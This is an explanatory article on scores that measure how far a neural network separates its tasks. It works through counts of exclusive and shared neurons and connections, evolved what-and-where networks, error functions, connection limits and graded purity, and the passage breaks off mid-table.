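# Counting task-exclusive neurons and connections: measures of how far a neural network has separated its tasks

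## What is counted: tasks, neurons, connections and the two directions of tracing

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce one number, its activity. Each weight belongs to a connection between two neurons and sets how strongly one influences the other. Neurons usually sit in layers: an input layer for the data, one or more hidden layers, and an output layer for the answer. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. Nobody normally assigns jobs to the hidden neurons, so any division of labour among them results from the wiring and the training.

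Many networks perform several tasks at once. In these multi-output networks, each task has its own group of output neurons. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a small example with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. It takes two numbers a and b in binary form and returns a+b, ab, a², b² and a(a+b) in five separate blocks of outputs. Each task could have its own hidden neurons, making the network equivalent to five smaller networks side by side, or every hidden neuron could serve every task. Most real networks lie somewhere between these extremes, and a family of measures quantifies where. "Degree of separation" is a convenient common name for these scores, which rise as more of the network serves only one task. In individual papers they are called degree of modularity, purity, overlap or specialization.

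### Why anyone wants the number

One reason to separate tasks is interference during learning. When a hidden neuron serves two outputs, corrections from both change the same incoming weights. If the error at one output calls for a larger weight and the error at the other calls for a smaller one, the corrections partly cancel. As Bullinaria explains in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, the network then performs worse than one with separate hidden neurons for each output. In *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the performance losses that appear when developers fine-tune a large language model on many tasks together to conflicting corrections to shared weights. Separation also protects what a network has already learned, because retraining it on one task cannot overwrite another task that uses different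 weights.

A high score is not good in itself. Bullinaria points out that giving every output a separate set of neurons wastes resources, and that a competent learning algorithm should cope with conflicting corrections without this separation. Solving one task can also help with another. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, give the example of a cluttered scene, where knowing what an object is helps to locate it.

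The other reason is the hope of understanding or editing one function at a time. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, argue that separating functions makes a network more robust and easier to interpret, because damage to one part leaves the others working and the critical points of failure are easy to find. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, built in this separation from the start of training. They trained a language model on short stories in English and Spanish and reserved a small part of every block for Spanish: 64 of its 2,048 hidden neurons and one of its 32 attention heads (the components that let one word draw on others). Text labelled as Spanish could change only the reserved part. Setting that part to zero after training removed much of the model's Spanish. Its English stayed mostly intact,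 though it was somewhat worse than that of a model trained with the labelled Spanish filtered out.

Tasks are less cleanly separated in models that nobody prepared in this way. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that in three current language models, the top fifth of components carried about 58, 51 and 47 percent of the measured causal effect on questions about hazardous knowledge. The effect is concentrated, but the rest is spread over a long tail of components, so an edit confined to the top fifth would miss roughly half of it.

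### The basic count

Take two tasks and some rule that decides, for each hidden neuron, which tasks it belongs to. Let N₁ be the number of neurons that belong to task 1 only, N₂ the number that belong to task 2 only, and N₁₂ the number that belong to both. The first two kinds are exclusive neurons and the last are shared neurons. (The notation follows Bullinaria, whose Nhid1, Nhid2 and Nhid12 count the hidden neurons with connections to one group of outputs, to the other, or to both.) Then

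$$\text{degree of separation} = \frac{N_1 + N_2}{N_1 + N_2 + N_{12}}$$

The score is 1 if the tasks share no neuron and 0 if they share every neuron that either of them uses. Neurons that the rule attributes to neither task are not counted. If 30 of 100 hidden neurons belong only to task 1, 20 only to task 2, 10 to both and 40 to neither, the score is 50/60, or 0.83. Including the 40 idle neurons in the denominator would give 0.5, and adding neurons that do nothing would then lower a network's score.

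The formula doesn't measure how evenly the exclusive neurons are split between the tasks. With 50 neurons exclusive to task 1, none exclusive to task 2 and 10 shared, the score is also 0.83, although task 2 has no neuron of its own. It is therefore useful to report the separate counts alongside the score.

The worse problem is that chance alone can produce a high score. If each of two tasks is assigned a random quarter of the neurons in a large network, about 37.5 percent of all neurons will belong to exactly one task and 6.25 percent to both, for a score of 0.86. If each task is assigned a random half, the score drops to 0.67. Neither figure reflects any organisation in the network. A stricter rule, which attributes fewer neurons to each task, raises the score even when the assignment is random, so two scores are comparable only if they were produced with the same cut-off or if each is reported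 with its own chance level.

With more than two tasks, the rule assigns each neuron a set of tasks. For m tasks there are 2^m − 1 possible non-empty sets, which gives the three sets above for two tasks and 31 for five (five single tasks, ten pairs, ten triples, five sets of four, and the full set). Shi and colleagues tally the weights of their five-task network by these 31 sets, layer by layer. Dividing the number of exclusive neurons by the number of attributed neurons reduces such a tally to a single score, but this score treats a neuron that serves two tasks the same as one that serves five. Purity, a graded score that runs from 1 for dependence on one task to 0 for equal dependence on all, keeps more of that difference.

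### The unit

The formula does not specify the attribution rule, and measures differ in which rule they use. The designer of a measure has to choose which unit to count, what kind of evidence ties that unit to a task, and in which direction to trace.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) count connections, or weights, rather than the more obvious unit, neurons. They argue that the weights perform the actual computation and that neurons can be mere "wires" that pass on the result. Two tasks may use the same neuron but entirely different connections, in which case counting connections shows much less sharing than counting neurons. For each task, they therefore use a binary mask that marks which weights to keep. A weight in both tasks' masks is shared, and a weight in only one is exclusive.

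Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) raise a different objection in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They argue that two computations can run through all the same neurons and still be separate, as long as each uses its own directions, meaning its own weighted combinations of the neurons' activities. If they are right, a large N₁₂ shows that tasks share neurons, but not that they share any computation.

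### The evidence

Wiring is the easiest evidence to obtain, because it requires no experiment. If no path of connections leads from a neuron to the outputs of task 2, the neuron cannot affect task 2. But many networks connect every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next, so we would attribute every neuron and connection in them to every task if we relied on wiring alone.

The sizes of the weights add information. Hüsken, Igel and Toussaint (2002), in *Task-dependent evolution of modularity in neural networks*, score the same networks once by wiring alone and once with weights included, and the two scores can differ. A network with many connections between its tasks can still look well separated on the weighted score if training has shrunk those connections to almost nothing.

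Activity is evidence of what happens when the network runs. Wang and colleagues, for instance, attribute a neuron to a task if its average activity over that task's examples exceeds a small threshold. This average is easy to compute even for a large model, but a neuron can be active during a task without contributing to the answer. Béna and Goodman borrow a comparison from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, in which an observer watching a car's speedometer learns how fast the car is going but very little about what moves it.

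Ablation gives more direct evidence of causation. The experimenter silences a neuron, a weight or a direction, usually by setting it to zero, and measures the loss on each task. Shi and colleagues did this one weight at a time and recorded the change in each of the five output blocks. The most persuasive pattern is a double dissociation, in which one ablation harms task A and spares task B while another does the reverse. But if two neurons do the same work, silencing either one alone may not increase the loss, and an experimenter who ablates neurons one at a time will then attribute neither to any task. Béna and Goodman, drawing on the literature on brain injuries, likewise warn that single-lesion experiments can be insufficient to establish what a part does.

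These kinds of evidence correspond to an old distinction between structural and functional modularity. Structural modularity means that the wiring or weights form groups of neurons, with dense connections inside each group and sparse ones between groups. Researchers often measure it with a Q score, which compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. Functional modularity is separation in what the parts do when the network runs or is damaged. Béna and Goodman found in small networks that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialization, so a claim about function requires running the network as well as computing a score from its wiring.

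### The direction

An input-side count classifies each neuron by the tasks whose inputs reach it, directly or through other neurons. An output-side count classifies each neuron by the tasks whose outputs it influences. Hüsken and colleagues describe both, calling them "bottom-up" and "top-down" respectively. The input-side count requires that each task have its own inputs and that the experimenter know which they are. Often neither condition holds. If two tasks use the same picture, every pixel is an input to both, so an input-side count based on wiring can't distinguish the tasks. The grouping of the outputs is usually known, because whoever built the network assigned each output to a task. This is a practical reason to use the output-side count, but it doesn't prove that the count captures what matters.

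The direction of tracing depends partly on the kind of evidence used. A neuron's activity on the examples of one task depends on what reaches the neuron, so it is evidence about the input side, while ablation measures the neuron's effect on the output. Two studies that seem to differ only in technique may therefore trace in opposite directions. Lange and colleagues grouped the hidden neurons of small networks by input-side and output-side criteria and found little agreement between the resulting groups. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) accordingly uses separate scores for how distinctly groups of neurons relate to inputs and to outputs.

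### Five neurons, counted from both ends

A toy network illustrates the difference. Task 1 has input A and output y1, and task 2 has input B and output y2. The network has five hidden neurons between the inputs and outputs, and we judge which tasks each neuron serves only from the wiring.

| Neuron | Reads | Feeds | Input side | Output side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | A | y1 | exclusive | exclusive |
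| h2 | B | y2 | exclusive | exclusive |
| h3 | A | y1 and y2 | exclusive | shared |
| h4 | A and B | y2 | shared | exclusive |
| h5 | A and B | y1 | shared | exclusive |

Three of the five neurons (h1, h2 and h3) are exclusive when counted from the inputs, which gives a degree of separation of 0.6. Each of them responds to only one task's input. Four (h1, h2, h4 and h5) are exclusive when counted from the outputs, which gives 0.8. Damage to any one of these four can spoil only one task's answer. The output count is also the relevant one for interference in training, since h3 is the only neuron whose incoming weight receives corrections from both tasks.

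Only h1 and h2 are exclusive on both sides, taking input from one task and feeding only that task's answer, which gives 0.4. This joint figure can't be calculated from the other two, because three of five and four of five could also have overlapped in three neurons. Both answers depend on both inputs, since B reaches y1 through h5 and A reaches y2 through h3 and h4. The joint figure matters because someone who saw only the 0.8 might think the two tasks were nearly independent.

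Counting connections instead of neurons changes the numbers again. Of the network's 13 connections, 12 are exclusive when traced from the outputs (0.92), since only the connection from A to h3 leads to both answers. Tracing from the inputs gives 11 of 13 (0.85), and the exceptions are the connections that leave h4 and h5. A connection can also be exclusive in both directions but for different tasks. The connection from A to h4, for example, carries only task 1's input and influences only task 2's answer. Three of the 13 connections cross between tasks in this way, and a measure of separation should detect them. A joint count therefore has to require the same task at both ends, and 7 of the 13 connections meet that requirement.

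## The what-and-where network: counting hidden neurons by their output connections

Counting hidden neurons by their output connections is easiest when some neurons have no connection to one task's outputs, because the wiring alone then determines which tasks each neuron can serve. The best-known networks of this kind perform two small visual tasks used in *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?* (Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn, 1989). In primates, one cortical pathway identifies objects and another processes their location. Rueckl and colleagues used the tasks to study whether dividing the work this way makes the two tasks easier to learn.

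### The task

The input is a crude retina, a 5-by-5 grid of cells that are each on or off. It shows one of nine shapes at a time. *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001) defines each shape as a different set of five lit cells within a 3-by-3 patch. The patch can be in any of nine positions, giving 81 possible patterns, and the network trains on all of them. It has nine "what" outputs and nine "where" outputs. For each pattern, one output in each group should be on and the other eight off.

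The network has 18 hidden neurons between the grid and the outputs, and each receives input from all 25 cells. Every hidden neuron connects to all 18 outputs in the fully shared version, but only to the nine outputs of one task in the split versions. Rueckl and colleagues compared how much error remained in each version after a fixed amount of training.

In *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000) report that the best split gave 14 neurons to "what" and 4 to "where". They attribute the imbalance to the greater difficulty of the "what" task. That task is probably harder because identity depends on how the five cells lie relative to one another, wherever they are in the grid, while position shows in which part of the grid is lit.

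Rueckl and colleagues found that splitting the network helped only under some circumstances, and only if both groups had enough neurons. In *Receptive Field Characteristics That Allow Parietal Lobe Neurons to Encode Spatial Properties*, O'Reilly, Kosslyn and colleagues (1990) report that the split network learned much more efficiently than the shared one when the ratio between the groups was right.

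The degree of separation does not measure whether this condition is met. The best split, with N₁ = 14, N₂ = 4 and N₁₂ = 0, scores 1, but so do an even split of 9 and 9 and the reverse split of 4 and 14. All 17 possible splits of the 18 neurons into two non-empty groups score 1.

Hidden neurons have to be counted by their output connections here because both tasks use the same picture. This count shows where a neuron's activity goes, not what information it carries. A neuron that feeds only the "what" outputs still receives input from cells of the picture whose state depends on where the shape is, so its activity will usually change as the shape moves. Similarly, recent studies cited in *Modeling the Cortical Visual Pathways Using Artificial Neural Networks* found information about both shape and location in both of the brain's visual pathways.

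### Interference at a shared weight

Di Ferdinando and colleagues explain that splitting the hidden neurons between the two tasks helps because it avoids interference, which occurs when the "what" task requires a shared weight to increase and the "where" task requires it to decrease.

The standard training procedure, backpropagation, makes the conflict easy to see. It works backwards from the errors at the outputs to a correction for each weight. For the weight from input cell i to hidden neuron j, the correction after one pattern is

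$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, x_i \, s_j \left( \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{what}} v_{jk}\,\delta_k \; + \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{where}} v_{jk}\,\delta_k \right)$$

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. The input x_i is 1 if the cell is lit and 0 if not, and s_j is a factor that depends on the hidden neuron's current sensitivity to its input. The weight from the hidden neuron to output k is v_jk, and δ_k is the error signal at that output, positive if the output should be higher. Suppose the "what" sum is +0.30 and the "where" sum is −0.25. The weight then moves in proportion to 0.05, which is a sixth of the change the "what" sum alone would produce and in the wrong direction for the "where" task. If the neuron has no connection to the "where" outputs, the second sum is absent and the weight moves in proportion to the full 0.30.

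All 25 weights into a neuron share the same bracketed expression, so a conflict at one weight also occurs at every other weight whose cell is lit. Di Ferdinando and colleagues can therefore treat "cross-talk", the literature's term for contradictory messages arriving at a hidden neuron, as nearly equivalent to "interference", its term for contradictory messages arriving at a weight.

Unlike the weights into the hidden layer, the weights from the hidden layer to the outputs cannot receive conflicting corrections from different tasks, even in the fully shared network. The correction to the weight from hidden neuron j to output k is the learning rate times the neuron's activity times δ_k, so it contains the error from output k only. Di Ferdinando and colleagues call a connection that plays a role in only one task "proprietary", and they define a module as all the connections that serve one particular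 task and no other. Although this definition is based on connections, their results, like most results on this network, are counts of neurons.

### Neurons and connections give different scores

In the fully shared network, no hidden neuron is exclusive, so the degree of separation is 0. It has 25 × 18 = 450 connections from the grid to the hidden neurons and 18 × 18 = 324 from the hidden neurons to the outputs. The 450 are all shared, since each leads to a neuron that feeds both tasks. Each of the 324 ends at an output that belongs to one task, so all of them are exclusive. Measured by connections, the degree of separation is therefore 324/774, or 42 percent, even though the network makes no division between its tasks.

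The 14/4 network has the same 450 connections into the hidden layer but only 18 × 9 = 162 out of it, for a total of 612. Of these, 476 serve "what" and 136 serve "where". None serves both, and the network scores 1 by either count.

For this task, the connection score runs from 0.42 to 1, while the neuron score runs from 0 to 1. If nine of the 18 hidden neurons are shared, the neuron score is 0.5, the middle of its range, and the connection score is 0.68, slightly below the middle of its range.

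The floor of 42 percent comes from the network's shape. In a fully shared network with one hidden layer, I inputs and O outputs, each hidden neuron has I shared incoming connections and O exclusive outgoing connections. The floor is therefore O/(I + O), whatever the number of hidden neurons. For 25 inputs and 18 outputs, this is 18/43. A retina with 100 cells would lower it to 18/118, or 15 percent, without changing how the tasks share the hidden layer. Someone comparing two networks by this score might therefore mistake the one with the coarser retina for the more separated one.

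Reporting each layer of connections separately avoids the problem. In the fully shared network, 0 of the 450 connections in the first layer are task-exclusive, compared with all 324 in the second. The first-layer count is the one that is relevant to interference.

### Letting the division evolve

Rueckl and colleagues wired their networks by hand, whereas Di Ferdinando and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, to find the wiring. Each network in a population of 100 has 18 architecture genes, one per hidden neuron, and each gene determines whether its neuron connects to the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. In every generation, the 20 networks with the smallest error on the 81 patterns each produce five offspring with random mutations.

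In one set of simulations, the genes also specified the weights, one gene for each of the 774 possible connections, and the networks did not learn. After 10,000 generations, the total error was still about 40, whereas backpropagation reduces the error of the best hand-wired network to practically zero. The table gives the average make-up of the final population in each of ten runs. The degree of separation follows from the three neuron counts. The bottom row comes from another set of simulations, in which only the wiring evolved and each network learned its weights.

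| Run | "Where" only | "What" only | Both | Degree of separation | "Where" error | "What" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.92 | 5.5 | 39.1 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 0.62 | 4.8 | 28.7 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 9.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 0.92 | 8.9 | 27.6 |
| 5 | 16.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.93 | 5.8 | 42.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 6.4 | 31.1 |
| 7 | 6.9 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 7.5 | 25.6 |
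| 8 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 8.4 | 28.6 |
| 9 | 14.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 5.9 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 14.8 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.96 | 8.2 | 44.3 |
| Weights learned (average of 10 runs) | 4.7 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 0.94 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

A population with random architecture genes would score about 0.67, because a third of its neurons would feed both tasks. Nine of the ten failed runs ended above this level, and their average is 0.86, so the tasks did separate by this measure.

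But in seven of the ten runs, more neurons went to the easy "where" task than to the hard "what" task. Di Ferdinando and colleagues explain this by the order in which the population improves. Early on, the networks that reproduce are those that do well at "where", which tend to have many "where" neurons. Once nearly every network is good at "where", being better at "what" would start to help a network reproduce, but by then random mutation fails to move enough neurons to the "what" task.

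Run 9 has 16.9 exclusive neurons and 1.1 shared ones, the same as the successful networks in the bottom row, so both have a degree of separation of 0.94. But run 9 divides its exclusive neurons between the tasks in nearly the opposite way, and its total error is 46.9, compared with 1.6 in the bottom row. A high degree of separation is therefore not evidence of a good division.

The division explains only part of the failure. In runs 1, 5, 9 and 10, fewer than four neurons, including shared ones, feed the "what" outputs, and the "what" error is between 39 and 44. In the other six runs, about ten or more neurons feed them, and the error is between 26 and 31, which is lower but still far from 1.6. Runs 3, 4 and 7 failed although most of their exclusive neurons feed the "what" outputs.

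The remaining problem is evolving the weights. Weights that suit one wiring may be useless under another. The genes also hold weights for connections the network lacks, so when a mutation adds a connection, its weight hasn't been adjusted to the rest of the network. Di Ferdinando and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the mutation rate of the architecture genes from the usual 5 percent. The final error rose to 60 at a rate of 10 percent, and fell to 25 at 1 percent and 22 at 0.1 percent. So changes in the wiring do interfere with evolving the weights, but making them rarer doesn't solve the task.

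Evolving only the weights of a suitable split network, with its architecture fixed, also had little success. Di Ferdinando and colleagues suspect a form of genetic linkage, in which a good mutation in one module's weights comes with a bad one in the other's, so the two survive or disappear together. This drawback of separation is unrelated to interference in training, and backpropagation avoids it by correcting each module from its own errors.

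When the networks learned their weights by backpropagation and only the wiring evolved, they had an average of 12.2 hidden neurons for "what", 4.7 for "where" and 1.1 for both. This is close to the best hand-wired split, which had 14 for "what" and 4 for "where".

The tendency for the harder task to take more neurons also appears without evolution. In *Formation and dynamics of modules in a dual-tasking multilayer feed-forward neural network*, Lam and Shin (1998) trained one network to approximate two independent functions. Two modules formed in the hidden layers during training, each handling mainly one function, and their sizes changed when Lam and Shin changed the functions' complexity. Whether a neuron that works mostly for one task counts as exclusive or shared depends on the cut-off.

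Training does not always produce modules like these. Bullinaria notes that standard training tends to spread the processing of every task over the whole hidden layer. The harder task also doesn't always get the larger share of the hidden layer. In *Modularity in a Connectionist Model of Morphology Acquisition*, a network has to identify both the root and the inflection of a word, and these tasks make conflicting demands on its short-term memory. The paper says such a conflict is likely to lead either to mediocre performance on both tasks or to a hidden layer dominated by the simpler task. Replacing the shared layer of 30 hidden neurons with two separate layers of 15 reduced the interference.

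### The error function

Bullinaria also evolved networks for the what-and-where task, but let more of the learning process vary. Nhid1, Nhid2 and Nhid12 are the numbers of hidden neurons that feed only the "what" output, only the "where" output, and both. Their total is fixed, so the wiring is defined by how many neurons feed "what" and how many feed "where". If 14 of 18 feed "what" and 10 feed "where", then 14 + 10 − 18 = 6 must feed both. The genes contain these two numbers, the learning rates and, in the later simulations, the ranges of the initial weights. Every network starts learning from random weights.

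Bullinaria's 2001 simulations, which used 18 hidden neurons and the same learning procedure as in 1989, confirmed the earlier findings. The populations started out sharing most of their hidden neurons but soon evolved to share almost none, with a division close to the one that Rueckl and colleagues had found best. When Bullinaria changed the error function, the measure of output error that training reduces, the populations evolved to share every hidden neuron and learned better than the separated ones. Changing the definition of fitness had little effect.

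The two error functions are the squared error and the cross-entropy. For outputs o and targets t they are

$$E_{\text{sq}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum (t-o)^2, \qquad E_{\text{ce}} = -\sum \left[\, t \ln o + (1-t)\ln(1-o) \,\right]$$

Squared error and cross-entropy are both smallest when every output equals its target, but they produce different corrections. Each output neuron in these networks passes its summed input through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps the output o between 0 and 1. Its slope, o(1 − o), is greatest at o = 0.5 and almost zero near 0 and 1. With squared error, the error signal δ at an output with target t is (t − o) multiplied by this slope. With cross-entropy, the slope cancels, leaving δ = t − o.

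When an output should be 1 but is 0.01, cross-entropy gives an error signal of 0.99. Squared error gives 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0098, which is roughly a hundred times smaller, so it barely corrects an output that is almost completely wrong.

This matters most in a shared network. As it trains on two tasks, corrections for one can push an output of the other to the wrong extreme, and with squared error the output then tends to stay there. Giving each task separate neurons prevents this push. With cross-entropy, the network recovers quickly from such errors and can use the extra connections that sharing provides. Bullinaria describes a trade-off between less interference and more flexibility, and the error function shifts the balance.

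If this explanation is right, fixing the slope while keeping the squared error should also remove the advantage of separation. Bullinaria tested this in 2007 with 32 hidden neurons and four variants of the training procedure.

| Error function | Treatment of the slope | Evolved wiring | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, targets 0 and 1 | none | separated | slowest |
| Squared error, targets 0.1 and 0.9 | keeps outputs away from the flat ends, with partial success | separated | faster |
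| Squared error, 0.1 added to the slope | slope never reaches zero | shared | close to the fastest |
| Cross-entropy | slope cancels | shared | fastest |

Adding 0.1 to the slope (third row) raises the error signal in the example above from 0.0098 to about 0.109. This small fix was enough to change the evolved wiring from fully separated to fully shared.

Bullinaria then let the error function itself evolve, as a mixture with a share μ of cross-entropy and 1 − μ of squared error. The correction to the weight from hidden neuron i, with activity h_i, to output j becomes

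$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, h_i \,(t_j - o_j)\,\big[(1-\mu)\,o_j(1-o_j) + \mu\big]$$

A value of μ around 0.1 has much the same effect as adding 0.1 to the slope. In populations of networks with 36 hidden neurons, μ rose almost to 1, all the hidden neurons became shared, and the networks learned the 81 patterns in about 18 passes. Full sharing also evolved at every network size Bullinaria tried, from 9 hidden neurons (the minimum for the task) to 1,000.

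Evolution can settle on a poor solution, so Bullinaria also forced each of the four variants to use the opposite wiring. Learning became significantly slower in all four. Yet cross-entropy and squared error with the repaired slope, when forced to use separate neurons, beat the two variants that favour separation. Bullinaria concludes that the choice of learning procedure matters more than having the right wiring.

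The cross-entropy result is more robust than the squared-error result. When the hidden layer was doubled to 36 neurons in the 2001 simulations, some squared-error populations separated, some did not and some were mixed, and a different random seed could change the outcome completely. The cross-entropy populations still shared all their neurons. Bullinaria reports that Hüsken and colleagues, who also followed graded scores during training on this task, found that a need for fast learning favoured separation under squared error but could not reproduce this under cross-entropy.

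Bowers and Bullinaria found a more serious exception in *Embryological Modelling of the Evolution of Neural Architecture*. Their genes specify rules by which a network grows from a single cell in a three-dimensional space, which allows many more kinds of wiring, including loops. When long connections were allowed, the best networks shared most of their hidden neurons between the tasks under both error functions. Separation under squared error may therefore depend on the limited range of wirings in the earlier simulations as well as on the slope of the sigmoid.

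### Limited connections

The simulations described so far ignored the physical limits on connections in a brain, where connections take up space and a neuron can reach only a small fraction of the others. Earlier simulations by Jacobs and Jordan had included a preference for short connections, and separated networks emerged. Di Ferdinando and colleagues object that Jacobs and Jordan had also fixed the neurons' positions in a way that favoured this outcome. Bullinaria avoided this problem by ignoring positions and limiting only the proportion of possible connections that a network may have.

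Let f be that proportion for the connections from the hidden layer to the outputs. With N hidden neurons in total and O₁ and O₂ outputs for the two tasks, Bullinaria's formula is

$$f = \frac{\big[(N_1 + N_{12})\,O_1 + (N_2 + N_{12})\,O_2\big]\, f_{HO}}{N\,(O_1 + O_2)}$$

The factor f_HO is the density within the blocks, meaning the fraction of possible connections that are present between a group of hidden neurons and a group of outputs it feeds. A network can meet a lower f by removing connections within its blocks, which lowers f_HO, or by turning shared neurons into exclusive ones, which lowers N₁₂.

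Suppose it does only the latter, so that the blocks stay full and f_HO = 1. The what-and-where task has nine outputs on each side, so O₁ = O₂ and the outputs cancel. Since N₁ + N₂ + N₁₂ = N,

$$f = \frac{N_1 + N_2 + 2N_{12}}{2N} = \frac{N + N_{12}}{2N}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad N_{12} = N\,(2f - 1)$$

The number of shared neurons falls linearly as f falls, reaching zero at f = 0.5. With 72 hidden neurons, all 72 are shared at f = 1, 36 at f = 0.75 and none at f = 0.5. The degree of separation is then 2(1 − f), so it measures only how many connections the network has lost.

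Bullinaria's evolved networks with 72 hidden neurons behaved almost exactly like this. The number of shared neurons fell nearly linearly as f decreased to one half, and stayed close to zero below that. The formula did not guarantee this result, because a network could also meet a limit of 0.75 by keeping all 72 neurons shared and dropping a quarter of the connections at random, which would give a degree of separation of 0. The nearly linear fall therefore indicates that giving up shared neurons was the better way to reduce connections for these two tasks.

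When f is below one half, no shared neurons remain, so the blocks themselves must have fewer connections. At f = 0.25, each block has half of its possible connections.

The turning point is exactly one half because the two tasks have the same number of outputs, so an exclusive neuron has half as many connections as a shared one, however the neurons are divided. If the tasks have different numbers of outputs, the turning point can shift. For example, if one task has three outputs and takes 70 percent of the neurons, and the other has two outputs and takes 30 percent, a fully separated network with full blocks has f = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

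Under these limits, separating the tasks is a way for a network to work with few connections. The networks learned faster when they had more connections, and training times rose sharply as f approached the minimum needed for the task. The sparsity penalties that Shi and colleagues study in their five-task network also favour fewer connections, though they act during training.

Limiting connection length had a similar but less reliable effect in the networks that Bowers and Bullinaria evolved. With cross-entropy, tighter limits led to far fewer shared neurons, and evolution took longer to find good networks. With squared error and the shortest limit, evolution found no network that could learn the tasks.

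### Other pairs of tasks

Memorizing 81 fixed patterns is an unusual problem, so Bullinaria checked whether the results held for tasks that require classifying unseen examples. The new networks had 200 hidden neurons and made two classifications from two numbers between 0 and 1. The numbers might represent measurable features of an animal, and the classifications might be whether it is good to eat and whether it is dangerous. Examples arrived in blocks of 400, and fitness depended on how soon a network classified a whole block correctly, answering each example before training on it.

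One pair of tasks combined a choice between two classes with a choice among three. With all connections available, the evolved networks shared their hidden neurons between the tasks, and they became more separated when fewer connections were available, just as in the what-and-where task. In another pair, both tasks were choices between two classes. The networks separated these tasks at every level of connectivity, even with all connections available and with the efficient training procedure that had favoured sharing before.

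Interference can thus outweigh the benefits of sharing even without the drawbacks of squared error. Bullinaria found that the balance depends on how much the two classifications overlap, how difficult each is relative to the other, the number of classes and the complexity of the boundaries between them. Both pairs of tasks separated consistently when fewer than half of the connections were available. Above that level, Bullinaria saw no simple general rule for predicting from a pair of tasks whether separation would help.

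## Graded purity: tracing dependence forward from inputs or back from outputs

Counting hidden neurons by their output connections works well for the what-and-where networks because they have a single hidden layer and a designer or a genetic algorithm removes connections in whole blocks. With several layers and irregular wiring, almost every neuron has some path to every task, so the count of task-exclusive neurons drops towards zero even if most of the paths that cross between tasks are weak. Hüsken and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no attribution with a graded one. They gave each neuron one share per task, with the shares adding up to 1, and scored the neuron by how unequal its shares are.

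### From shares to a score

The measure is designed for a completely separable problem. The inputs fall into m groups X₁ to X_m, and each of the m outputs depends on one group only:

$$y_j = f_j(X_j), \qquad j = 1, \dots, m$$

Separate networks with no connections between them could solve such a problem, so any mixing inside a single network is unnecessary. The what-and-where problem does not qualify, because both of its tasks use the whole picture.

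The calculation starts at the inputs. An input neuron in group j has a share of 1 for task j and 0 for every other task. Every later neuron i takes a weighted average of the shares of the neurons that feed it:

$$d_i(j) = \frac{\sum_k |w_{ik}|\, d_k(j)}{\sum_k |w_{ik}|}$$

Here w_ik is the weight of the connection from neuron k to neuron i, and the bars denote absolute value. In *Biasing the Evolution of Modular Neural Networks*, Landassuri-Moreno and Bullinaria write the same rule in two steps, first adding up the weighted shares and then dividing by their total.

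The next step is the variance of a neuron's shares around their mean, which is always 1/m:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(d_i(j) - \frac{1}{m}\right)^2$$

The variance is 0 if the neuron depends equally on all tasks. It reaches its maximum of (m − 1)/m² if the neuron depends on one task only. Dividing by this maximum gives the neuron's purity, which runs from 0 to 1, and the network's score is the average purity of its N hidden and output neurons:

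$$p_i = \frac{m^2}{m-1}\,\sigma_i^2, \qquad \text{degree of separation} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i$$

For two tasks the formula becomes very simple. Since d₁ + d₂ = 1, each share lies (d₁ − d₂)/2 away from one half, so the variance is (d₁ − d₂)²/4. The maximum is 1/4, and therefore

$$p = (d_1 - d_2)^2$$

Squaring makes the measure strict. A neuron with shares of 75 and 25 percent has a purity of 0.25, and one with shares of 90 and 10 percent has a purity of 0.64. A purity of 0.5 requires a split of about 85 to 15.

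With more than two tasks, a neuron that depends equally on k of the m tasks has a purity of (m − k)/(k(m − 1)). For five tasks, this gives 1, 0.375, 0.17, 0.06 and 0 as k goes from one to five.

Hüsken and colleagues use both the weight version of the formula, given above, and an architecture version, which gives every existing connection the same weight and so depends only on the wiring. If the architecture score is 1, the weight score must also be 1, because no path crosses between the tasks. But a high weight score does not guarantee a high architecture score. For example, a neuron that receives input from one pure neuron for each task, with weights of 2 and 0.02, has a weight purity of 0.96 but an architecture purity of 0.

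In their worked example, the network has six hidden and output neurons, three of them pure. Its architecture score is 577/864, or 0.67. Counting only the pure neurons would give 0.5. The architecture score is higher because it also includes the three mixed neurons, whose purities average about one third.

### The five-neuron network again

The output-side version runs the same calculation backwards. The outputs start as pure, and every earlier neuron averages the shares of the neurons it feeds. The score covers the hidden and input neurons. The toy network, with inputs A and B, hidden neurons h1 to h5, outputs y1 and y2, and equal weights, shows how the graded scores differ from the counts. The table gives each neuron's shares for tasks 1 and 2.

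| Neuron | Input-side shares | Purity | Output-side shares | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | start | – | 5/8, 3/8 | 1/16 |
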